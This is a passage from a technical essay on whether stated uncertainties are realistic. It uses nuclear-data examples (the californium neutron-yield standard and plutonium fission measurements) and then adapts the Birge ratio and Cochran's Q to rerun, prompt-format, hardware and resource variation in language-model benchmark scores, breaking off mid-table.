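A simpler check applies to anything measured relative to a standard. If twenty laboratories measure plutonium's neutron yield as a ratio to californium's, all twenty results contain the error of the californium value, and their average cannot be more accurate than that value. Neudecker (2021), in *Definitions for Testing Whether Evaluated Nuclear Data Relative Uncertainties are Realistic in Size*, proposes that software issue an error message whenever a quantity's evaluated error is smaller than the error of the standard it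 was measured against. The legitimate exceptions are mainly quantities that several laboratories have measured without using the standard.

### The unsettled californium error

Neudecker, a co-author of both papers on the californium standard, told the committee responsible for it in January 2025 that recent work supported neither 0.13 nor 0.42 per cent. She cited the physical bounds and a re-evaluation by Croft and colleagues, for which her slide gives an error of 14.3 per cent. This is apparently a misprint. Croft, Favalli and McElroy (2020), in *A review of the prompt neutron nu-bar value for 252Cf spontaneous fission*, give 3.7573 ± 0.0056, an error of 0.15 per cent. (Their value is for prompt neutrons only, and leaves out the few that the fission fragments emit later.)

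An error of 0.15 per cent is much closer to the old standard's 0.13 per cent than to the new standard's 0.42 per cent. Croft and colleagues used fourteen measurements and estimated the correlations between them, and other ways of averaging gave errors of similar size. The case against 0.13 per cent therefore depends mainly on the physical bounds. Capote and colleagues mention doubts about whether the re-evaluation included all the missing errors and correlations. If it did not, its error would be too small for the same reason as the old one. Croft and colleagues question whether an error of 0.42 per cent is credible when two single experiments have stated errors of 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, according to Neudecker's slides. The minimum rule for nuclear structure data would give 0.22 per cent, the error that Spencer and colleagues stated.

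A working group reviewed the experiments one by one in five meetings between April and July 2025. Neudecker (2026), in *Updates to the GMA database and 252Cf evaluations for the next release*, reports that the group found more open questions than expected. Many concerned Spencer's measurement, which carries 26 per cent of the weight. The full set passes the Birge test, but by my calculation, leaving out Spencer's measurement would lower the mean by 0.17 per cent, more than the old standard's whole error.

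The group also identified possible shared errors. Scintillators detect neutrons through gamma rays, but fission fragments can also emit gamma rays during the counting window. The data needed to correct for these gamma rays are poorly known, and the correction could be a major source of error for every scintillator measurement. Neudecker thought new experiments and theoretical work should come before any reduction in the standard's error, and asked the committee whether to wait for them. Noguere (2026), in *Update of the Thermal Neutron Constant database*, still listed the californium error among the items to update before the next release.

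### Measuring by a different method

Capote and colleagues describe two ways to detect a bias common to all the data. One is to use the evaluated value in a calculation, such as the multiplication of neutrons in a reactor, and compare the result with a measurement. But such a calculation has many inputs, and a disagreement rarely shows which one is wrong. Two wrong inputs can also compensate for each other.

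The other is to measure the same quantity by a method with different weaknesses. For californium, Croft and colleagues recommend a counter filled with helium-3, which would avoid the problem with gamma rays. For the plutonium-239 fission cross section, physicists have already tried a new detector, the fission time projection chamber (fissionTPC). Traditional fission chambers count the fragments of split nuclei. The fissionTPC also reconstructs each fragment's track in three dimensions, so its users can measure properties such as the evenness of the sample and the shape of the neutron beam, which earlier experimenters often had to estimate. The fissionTPC's users aimed for a total error below 1 per cent. *Remeasurement of the 239Pu(n,f)/235U(n,f) Cross-Section Ratio* (Dongwi, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit for conventional chambers at 3 to 5 per cent.

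The first fissionTPC result, published in 2021, gave the ratio of the plutonium-239 cross section to that of uranium-235. It was almost 2 per cent higher than the value in ENDF/B-VIII.0, the US library of evaluated data, and the offset was nearly the same at every neutron energy. The experimenters suspected their plutonium sample. They had determined its mass only after exposing it to the neutron beam, which might have damaged it. The sample's unevenness also required a correction of 3 to 5 per cent, although this correction varied with energy, unlike the offset.

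Snyder (2024), in *Remeasurement of 239Pu(n,f)/235U(n,f) with the fissionTPC*, recalls that the fissionTPC team recommended its result to evaluators only for how the 239Pu(n,f)/235U(n,f) ratio changes with energy, not for its absolute level, and lists "confirmation bias & circumstantial evidence" as the reasons. The team had counted disagreement with the accepted value against its measurement, although one purpose of using a new detector was to detect a fault in that value.

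The group then repeated the experiment with a much more uniform plutonium sample, made by depositing vapour. A misunderstanding with the manufacturer left the plutonium and uranium samples with different diameters, so the experimenters still had to correct for how each overlapped the beam. The new result agreed with the first within its errors and was again about 2 per cent high.

This agreement rules out a fault peculiar to the first sample. It does little to rule out faults in the detector or the beam, because both experiments used the same type of detector at the same facility, and results from one method can share an error however many there are. When preparing the data for the next standards, Neudecker added 1.1 per cent to the new result's uncertainty to cover two possible errors of this kind. One is a background of slow neutrons, which depends on the unknown amount of water in the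 surrounding concrete. The other is a distortion from the plutonium's own radiation that makes the sample look larger than it is.

Other new measurements do not show the offset. Silano and members of the fissionTPC group made one of them with a more traditional fission chamber. *Low uncertainty measurement of the 239Pu(n,f) cross section at n_TOF* (2026) also reports agreement with the reference cross section. But that experiment set its absolute scale by matching a reference value at low energy, so any error in that value would also affect its results.

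In *Fission cross sections* (February 2026), Neudecker put the offset at more than 1.5 per cent and said that its physical cause was still not understood. Increasing the cross section by that much would raise Jezebel's calculated multiplication by over 1,000 pcm. She added that the offset made the enlarged error in ENDF/B-VIII.0 look realistic. Evaluators had raised that error to cover discrepancies of unknown origin, and its contribution for Jezebel had grown from 331 to 903 pcm. Since a 1 per cent change in the cross section shifts Jezebel's calculated multiplication by about 900 pcm, these figures correspond to errors of roughly 0.4 and 1.0 per cent. An offset of 1.5 per cent is about four times the old error and one and a half times the new one.

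I think this reasonably supports enlarging the plutonium error, but not by any particular amount, since the fault may lie in the fissionTPC. It does not support enlarging the californium error, because no new method has produced a conflicting value there. Neudecker wants experiments designed to find out what went wrong in earlier ones. She argues that evaluators cannot reduce the error until physicists know which old measurements to trust.

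## The right error to compare with when every run uses the same questions

Repeated runs of a model on one benchmark share a source of error because they all use the same items. The benchmark's usual error bar includes this shared error, so the scores scatter less than the error bar predicts, and the Birge ratio can stay below one even when the prompt format or the grader has a substantial effect. The californium experiments probably shared errors too, but their stated errors left those out, so the ratio stayed near one. For repeated benchmark runs, the test works only if it compares the scatter with a smaller error that leaves out the choice of items.

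No published paper appears to apply the Birge ratio by name to language-model benchmarks, so the calculations below adapt the test to them. The nearest use by name is in computational chemistry, where Pernot shows that his variance check on predictions is approximately a squared Birge ratio. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026) studies a related effect in which language-model scores often vary more between repeated evaluations than simple right-or-wrong sampling predicts.

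### What the usual error bar contains

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that someone could have asked. If $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $\bar{s}$ the average over $n$ items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

When every item is simply right or wrong and the model gets a fraction $p$ right, this is almost exactly

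$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 70 per cent on 500 items has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points. This error measures how far the score may lie from the model's average over the whole population of questions, not how far a second run on the same 500 items is likely to differ from the first.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about which errors its intervals include. They reflect the finite set of test problems for the models that were trained, but not variation between training seeds. The paper reports the seeds' results separately.

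### Variance between and within items

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gets item $i$ right on any one attempt. The variance $p(1-p)$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - p)^2}_{\sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\sigma_w^2}.$$

The between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$ is large when some items are much harder for the model than others. The within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$ is large when the model often gets the same item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Dividing each variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives the *item-sampling error* and the *rerun error*, respectively. The usual error bar combines them in quadrature.

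Two models can have the same usual error bar even if their variance is split very differently within and between items. One imaginary model always solves the same 350 of 500 items and always fails the other 150, so its within-item variance is zero and every run gives exactly 70 per cent. Another has a 70 per cent chance of solving each item, so all its variance is within items and its runs scatter by 2.05 points.

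Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems. They ran every problem five times under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3, and submitted the code to the problem site's automatic judge. The table shows three of the models under the more detailed prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the published variances and are in percentage points for a single run.

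| Model | Score, % | Between items | Within items | Usual error | Rerun error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 0.188 | 0.055 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7 | 0.218 | 0.011 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

On average across the models, about 80 per cent of problems gave the same result on all five runs. For the median model, only about a quarter of the variance was between runs of the same problem.

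On another benchmark most items were unstable. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests models on 200 multiple-choice questions that involve operating a scientific simulator. In four runs of one set-up of GPT-5.1, 42 items were always right, 40 were always wrong and the other 118 (59 per cent) varied between runs. These counts put the within-item variance between 0.15 and 0.20, when the total variance cannot exceed 0.25. A tester therefore needs some evidence before assuming what share of a new benchmark's variance is within items.

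### How the usual error hides a format effect

Suppose a tester runs a model on the same 500 items under several prompt formats. The model gets 70 per cent right on average, with a between-item variance of 0.14 and a within-item variance of 0.07. The choice of format shifts the whole score with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 1.5 points. Since the runs have the same number of items and about the same accuracy, their errors are equal, and the Birge ratio is the standard deviation of the scores divided by that error.

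The rerun error is $\sqrt{0.07/500}$, or 1.18 points. The scores scatter by

$$\sqrt{1.18^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.91 \text{ points}.$$

When every run uses the same questions, item sampling adds nothing to the spread between scores, because an unusually easy set of items raises every score alike. Dividing the observed spread of 1.91 by the usual error of 2.05 gives an $R$ of about 0.93, which looks like excellent agreement, but dividing it by the rerun error gives about 1.6.

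If the format had no effect, $R$ would be about 1 with the rerun error and 0.58 with the usual one. The format effect raises $R$ with either error, but with the usual error $R$ starts so low that the increase is easy to miss. The usual error therefore fails JCGM's condition for comparing predicted with observed spread.

If the format effects are normally distributed, a test at the 95 per cent level with ten formats has a 69 per cent chance of detecting them using the rerun error, but a 2 per cent chance using the usual error. That 2 per cent is below the 5 per cent rate at which a correct test gives false alarms.

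Published data from trained models show the same problem. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. They note that the standard deviation of the scores across seeds is generally well below the 95 per cent interval for a single model. That interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a fair comparison uses one standard error instead. The standard deviation across seeds is still smaller than one standard error in 9 of the 14 rows of their table.

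One of the nine rows is a version of the knowledge test MMLU in which the tester takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This involves no random draws, so rerunning one model would give practically the same score, and the rerun error is close to zero. Nearly all the scatter must therefore come from differences between the trained models, yet the ratio of the scatter to the usual error is only 0.55. Madaan and colleagues rightly conclude that the seed figure is closer to what a developer needs when comparing training data.

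### The effect of benchmark size

A format effect that shifts the whole score is an additive component, so $R$ rises as more items reduce the rerun error:

$$R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma_w^2}}.$$

The table applies this to the same model and the same effect of 1.5 points.

| Items | Rerun error, points | R with rerun error | R with usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.65 | 1.15 | 0.66 |
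| 500 | 1.18 | 1.61 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.59 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

An $R$ of 1.6 on one benchmark and 4.1 on another can therefore reflect the same sensitivity to format. Multiplying the larger benchmark's error bar by the smaller one's ratio of 1.6 would widen it too little, and the reverse would widen the smaller one's far too much. To compare benchmarks, a tester should estimate $\tau$, in points, from each ratio, using the rerun error as the stated error, which gives 1.5 in every row. Even $\tau$ may differ between benchmarks, since format can matter more for long calculations than for multiple-choice questions. It also tends to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, because few wrong answers are left for a better format to correct.

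Averaging several runs under each format has the same effect as adding items. With five runs per format, the rerun error falls to 0.53 points and $R$ rises to about 3.0, although the formats differ as much as before.

### Estimating the rerun error from repeated answers

A tester who has $K$ answers to every item can estimate the within-item variance directly. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the fraction of the answers to item $i$ that are right,

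$$\hat{\sigma}_w^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i).$$

The factor $K/(K-1)$ corrects for the small number of answers per item. Miller uses this estimate, as do Zhou and colleagues. With two runs, the estimate is half the fraction of items whose result changes. In the example, about 70 of the 500 items would change between runs, which gives 0.14/2 = 0.07.

When a benchmark is run several times on the same questions, the results on individual items give a much more precise estimate of the score's variance between runs than the standard deviation of the total scores does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 items, five runs and a 50 per cent chance of success on each item. The variance estimated from the five scores is typically off by 71 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when it is estimated from the items. This makes the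 variance of the score-based estimate about 500 times larger. The item-based estimate is more precise because it averages over 100 small experiments, while the other uses only five numbers.

It also largely avoids the false alarms that occur when laboratories estimate their errors from a few readings. With 500 items and two runs, the estimated rerun error in the example would be accurate to about 6 per cent. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for estimating the variance components. More runs improve the estimates, but the number of problems limits how accurate they can get.

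The two methods agree only if random variation is independent across items. Wang points out that this holds for sampling seeds but not for training seeds, since one training run affects the answers to many items at once. A prompt format can also affect many answers at once. The scores then vary more than expected from the item-level variance estimate, and the ratio of the two variance estimates is $R^2$.

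Statisticians already have this test for a table of right and wrong answers. They call it Cochran's $Q$, although it differs from the $Q$ of meta-analysis. Rearranging its formula gives

$$Q = \frac{\sum_j (S_j - \bar{S})^2}{\hat{\sigma}_w^2/n},$$

where $S_j$ is the score of run $j$ and $\bar{S}$ their average. This is chi-squared with the rerun error as the stated error, so $R = \sqrt{Q/(K-1)}$. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses it to test whether different models score equally well on the same items.

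Zhou and colleagues applied it to identical reruns. Summed over 14 models, $Q$ was 42.7 for one prompt and 53.8 for the other, each on 56 degrees of freedom. The pooled ratios are 0.87 and 0.98, as expected if only sampling varied. With the usual errors, they would have been roughly half as large. The test might have missed a gradual change in the service, because the five runs of each problem were requests in a single batch whose order of processing is unknown.

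For PHREEQC-MCQ-200 the ratio is higher. The counts of changed items imply a rerun error of 2.7 to 3.1 points, and the paper reports a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs. That gives an $R$ of 1.3 to 1.5. The 95 per cent limit for four runs is 1.61, so chance is still a reasonable explanation.

To find out whether the format matters at all, testers should estimate the within-item variance from runs with identical settings. If they instead estimate it from runs that each use a different format, and each format makes some items easier and others harder, $\hat{\sigma}_w^2$ includes those changes as if sampling had caused them. The test then detects only a shift in the average that is too large for such changes to explain. This second version is the better guide to a larger benchmark, where changes in opposite directions average out. The two versions differ most at temperature zero,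 where identical reruns hardly vary, so almost any difference between formats produces a very large $R$ in the first version.

### When only a score and the number of items are available

Many reports give no item-level results, but the usual error still gives an upper limit on the correct one, because $\sigma_w^2$ cannot exceed $p(1-p)$. If single runs on the same items give an $R$ significantly above one even with the usual error, the correct ratio is at least as high, and the runs vary by more than independent sampling can explain. A ratio near or below one is not evidence that the runs agree, because the usual error may be too large.

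Doing better requires assuming a value for the within-item share. Wang finds that the accuracies of individual items often follow a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$. In that case, exactly half of $p(1-p)$ is within items, and the rerun error is 0.71 times the usual error. In the 500-item example, this assumption would give an $R$ of 1.3 instead of 1.6.

A share of half is a sensible default, but the conclusion may depend on it. In the example, Zhou and colleagues' median share of about a quarter would give a Birge ratio of 1.8, which is above the limit of 1.37 for ten formats. The two-thirds that Miller derives for items spread evenly from impossible to certain would give 1.1, which is below it. When the result depends on the assumed share in this way, a tester needs a second run with item-level results more than a better guess at the share.

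A share of the variance measured at one temperature may also be wrong at another. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that most of the variance was between items at a temperature of 0.2 and within items at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Miller gives an extreme theoretical case with true-or-false questions, in which lowering the temperature to zero removes the variance within items but triples the variance between them.

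This comparison requires knowing which kind of error a report gives. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that most published error bars have no clear label. Anthropic, for example, has described some of its own as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for using intervals that cover only the variation between reruns. Those intervals would be too narrow to express the uncertainty about a model's ability, but they are close to what this test requires.

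Reports that average several runs are especially confusing. For five runs of the 500-item example, three formulas are in use:

| Error of the five-run average | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based | $\sqrt{(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K)/n}$ | 1.75 |
| Pooled | $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(Kn)}$ | 0.92 |
| Rerun | $\sqrt{\sigma_w^2/(Kn)}$ | 0.53 |

The pooled formula treats 2,500 answers as 2,500 independent items. Miller warns against it, and *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) connects it to what ecologists call pseudoreplication, counting repeated measurements of one subject as separate subjects. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. In their simulations, nominal 95 per cent intervals of this kind contained the model's true average over all possible problems only 60 to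 72 per cent of the time, but almost always contained its true average on the given problems.

The rerun error is the right one for the consistency test but a poor choice for a general error bar. In the same simulations, intervals based on it contained the average score over all possible problems between 12 and 48 per cent of the time. Any statement about what the model can do must also include the item-sampling error.

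A reader who knows the score $p$ and the number of items $n$ can often work out which error a report gives. A figure close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is probably the usual standard error, and one about twice as large is probably half the width of a 95 per cent interval. A much smaller figure suggests pooling or a rerun error.

### When item sampling does add to the scatter

The item-sampling error cancels only if the items are the same. If each tester draws a fresh set from a very large pool, some get easier sets than others, and the usual error is the right one to compare with. For random subsets of $m$ items from a fixed pool of $n$, the expected variance of the scores lies in between:

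$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}.$$

If several testers each draw their own 500 items from a pool of 5,000, the expected scatter in the example is 1.98 points, close to the usual 2.05. If they all reuse one tester's subset, the expected scatter falls back to 1.18.

Small differences between item sets can matter on a short benchmark. Zhou and colleagues had to drop one of their 100 problems because a batch job returned no response for it, which changed a model's score by up to 0.72 points. A new edition of a benchmark may also be harder on purpose, in which case the old and new scores measure different quantities and a high ratio does not mean that the error bars are too small.

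Fresh item sets also expose errors in how testers treat related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of its questions, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for this by adding up the deviations in each group before squaring them:

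$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the groups.

For DROP this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of 3.05, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

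If several testers used different DROP-style passages and each reported the simple error, their scores would have an $R$ of about 3, and multiplying the errors by 3 would be the right correction. If they all used the same passages, the effect of clustering would cancel along with the rest of the item-sampling error, and the Birge test could not detect that the published error bars were three times too small.

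Clustering can affect reruns too if the model answers related questions in one conversation, because an early mistake may carry over to later answers. Miller gives a version of the within-item variance that includes these correlations. A tester who leaves them out could mistake the extra scatter for a format effect.

### Small benchmarks and extreme scores

The error formulas and critical values both rely on the normal curve, which fits badly when there are few items or the score is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that conventional error bars are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of items but usually far too small for short, specialised ones.

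If a model gets 40 out of 40, the formula gives an error of zero, and the run receives infinite weight in the average. Runs with 39 and 36 correct have stated errors of 2.5 and 4.7 points, so the higher score gets more weight only because it is higher. This pulls the weighted mean up to 95.9 per cent, compared with a plain mean of 93.75. Runs of the same model on the same items should therefore share one error, calculated from all of them together, as in Cochran's $Q$.

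Even then, the relevant count is the number of items whose results vary between runs, which may be far smaller than $n$. The steadiest model in Zhou and colleagues' study gave mixed results on only 5 of the 99 problems. When they simulated a model with that model's variances, nominal 95 per cent intervals for the fixed benchmark contained the true value 91 per cent of the time, compared with 94.5 per cent for a model whose answers changed more often.

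For two runs, chi-squared depends on nothing but the changed items. If $b$ items are right only in the first run and $c$ only in the second,

$$R^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose 70 of 500 items change, 44 in one direction and 26 in the other. The scores differ by 3.6 points and $R$ is 2.15, above the limit of 1.96. With the usual error, $R$ would be 1.24, which passes. An exact calculation, which treats each changed item as a coin toss, gives a p-value of about 4 per cent, so it and the chi-squared test both find the difference significant at the 95 per cent level. But if only five items change, all in the same direction, $R$ is 2.24 and the chi-squared p-value is 2.5 per cent, while the exact p-value is 6.25 per cent. This is the smallest exact p-value that five changed items can give, so they can never be significant at the 95 per cent level by the exact calculation.

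With more than two runs, a tester can shuffle each item's results among the runs, recalculate chi-squared, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a chi-squared at least as large as the original value. Shuffling keeps the difficulty of every item fixed and does not assume a normal distribution, but it still assumes that random variation on one item is independent of random variation on the others.

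## Scatter from reruns, prompt formats and graders

Several teams have measured the omitted sources of variation by changing one part of a test and holding the rest fixed. They report standard deviations, ranges or shares of variance rather than Birge ratios, so I converted their figures to the ratios below. The error I compare the scatter against differs between studies because few of them publish item-level results.

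### Repeated runs under identical settings

The largest rerun experiment on multi-step tasks is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus. They used SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must repair 500 real faults in open-source software. They paired three models with two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and ran each pairing ten times at the temperature recommended by the model's developers and ten times at zero. The table shows six of the twelve set-ups. Scores and errors are in percentage points, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

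| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation of ten runs | Usual error | R with usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 2.15 | 0.51 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.91 | 0.73 |
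| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.86 | 0.97 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. These ranges overstate the typical scatter, because ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average. All the ratios in the table are below one, as expected when every run uses the same tasks and the standard error used for comparison includes item sampling.

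The rerun error is a better yardstick, and the paper gives enough information to estimate it for two set-ups. DeepSWE on R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 would solve 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. For Devstral 2 on nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the figures are 76.2 and 49.1 per cent. If the chances of solving individual tasks follow a beta distribution, the within-item variance is about 0.09 for DeepSWE and 0.065 for Devstral. The rerun errors are then 1.3 and 1.1 points, and the Birge ratios are 1.1 and 1.0, well below the 95 per cent limit of 1.37 for ten runs.

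In these two set-ups, the scatter is about what independent attempts at each task would produce. A single run's score is uncertain by more than a point, but the rerun error already accounts for that.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variance between runs. Pooled over the six pairings, the variance was about 1.5 times as high at zero as at the recommended temperature, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSWE's average score fell at zero by 15 points on R2E-Gym and 11 on nano-agent, while Devstral's hardly changed on either. Because temperature had a consistent effect on DeepSWE's score, a tester who treated it as random variation would get an error bar that describes neither setting.

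Wang split the variance of the difference between two models' scores into a part from the choice of questions and a part from rerunning the models. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, the rerun part was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from reruns.

Zhou and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the median model's variance on programming problems was between runs. This seems to contradict the result above, but they analysed the score of one model at a time. The same questions tend to be hard for two similar models, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation in difficulty but not the models' random errors. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference between two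 typical models is about 6 points if the tester ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, 4 if the tester compares them question by question, and 1 to 2 if the tester also averages over many runs.

### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, find more variation than binomial sampling predicts on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, which tests agents on tasks that need software tools. Statisticians call this excess *overdispersion*.

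Their analysis starts from the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each agent $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $b_j$, and predicts that the agent will solve the task with probability

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

A binomial model treats $K$ attempts by the same agent at the same task as $K$ tosses of a coin with this probability. The beta-binomial model adds a step. It first draws the coin's probability at random, in the usual notation from

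$$p_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa\mu_{ij},\ \kappa(1-\mu_{ij})\big),$$

and then tosses that coin $K$ times. The *concentration parameter* $\kappa$ controls how closely $p_{ij}$ follows the prediction. When $\kappa$ is very large, $p_{ij}$ is almost exactly $\mu_{ij}$ and the model reduces to the binomial. When $\kappa$ is small, $p_{ij}$ is often near zero or one, so an agent tends to solve a task on every attempt or on none. The fraction of attempts that succeed has variance

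$$\frac{\mu_{ij}(1-\mu_{ij})}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\kappa+1}\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the average of $R^2$ when $R$ is calculated with binomial errors. With five attempts and a $\kappa$ of 3, it equals 2, so the binomial errors are too small by a factor of 1.41. With one attempt, it equals 1 for any $\kappa$, so a single run of each task cannot reveal overdispersion.

Buran and Čadek use one $\kappa$ for a whole benchmark. The beta-binomial model fitted both benchmarks much better, which is consistent with high overdispersion. The ranking of agents hardly changed (rank correlation at least 0.995), but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

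*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, reports the same pattern. Its beta-binomial model predicted held-out results better than the binomial one by 155 units of log probability, with a standard error of 21. The beta-binomial model did not improve further when vulnerabilities could differ in how sharply they separated strong systems from weak ones.

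These findings are compatible with the Birge ratios near one on SWE-bench Verified, because extra variance does not always make total scores scatter more between runs. An agent may be better at some tasks than its overall ability suggests, for example because it knows one programming library unusually well. Its chance of solving each task is still the same in every run, so its total scores scatter no more than the rerun error predicts. They scatter less than the Rasch probabilities imply, because tasks that an agent nearly always or nearly never solves add little variation.

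The chances of success may also change between sessions. If a website that many tasks depend on is down for a day, every attempt that day is more likely to fail, and the total scores do scatter more. A beta-binomial model fits both cases equally well unless the data record which attempts belong to the same session. Overdispersion relative to a Rasch model is therefore good evidence that binomial errors understate the uncertainty about an agent's ability, but weaker evidence that a repeated run would give an unexpectedly different score.

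### Rounding errors and computing resources

At temperature zero, hardware alone can make a score on a small benchmark vary as much as random guessing would. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 hardware settings, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes (the number of questions handled together).

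The widest variation was for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The usual standard error for 30 problems is largest at 50 per cent accuracy, where it is 9.13 points, so the Birge ratio is at least 1.0 whatever the model's accuracy. But the scores came from only 12 settings, and the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 6.5 to 15.5 points.

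The standard deviation was 5.74 points in another 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely and zero with 32-bit numbers, so rounding caused all the scatter. Two models that do not write out long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on the same problems. On the larger MATH500, the two reasoning models varied by 1.0 and 1.6 points in bfloat16.

Reruns on one fixed machine may hardly vary, so they would give a poor estimate of the within-item variance. It is more useful to treat each hardware setting as a new random draw of rounding errors and estimate the variance from answers that change between settings.

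*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) helps explain why some models vary more than others. It found that rounding changes token probabilities by similar amounts in every model. These changes were negligible for probabilities close to zero or one and large for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore has more chances to change the outcome when a model often gives two tokens similar probabilities or writes long answers. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most probable tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning models. They recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero.

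Agents' benchmark scores also depend on the computer the agent uses. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level.

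Raising the memory limit to three times the recommendation reduced crashes from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of tasks but barely changed the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Raising it further increased the score by almost 4 points, while crashes fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The extra memory let the model use approaches that would otherwise have been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

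Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. If the within-item variance was between 0.065 and 0.09, as in the two SWE-bench set-ups above, the rerun error of each average was 0.5 to 0.6 points. The two scores then have an $R$ between 1.7 and 2.0, which is borderline against the limit of 1.96. The scores also rose steadily at the intermediate memory levels, which makes a real effect more likely.

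More memory raised the score on both benchmarks, so the effect of resource limits is poorly modelled as a random component with an average of zero. Testers can instead fix the limit and report it. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

Correcting a benchmark can have a larger one-sided effect on scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions were too specific, and some automatic checks did not match the task's requirements. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking changed little. Combining scores from before and after the repairs would produce a high Birge ratio, but those scores measure performance on different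 tasks.

### Training seeds and checkpoints

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues made early measurements of the variation between trained models, using ten training seeds. Dividing the standard deviation across seeds by the usual error gives ratios from 0.40 to 1.61 across 14 benchmark versions. The table shows six of these versions, with errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation across seeds | Usual error | R with usual error |
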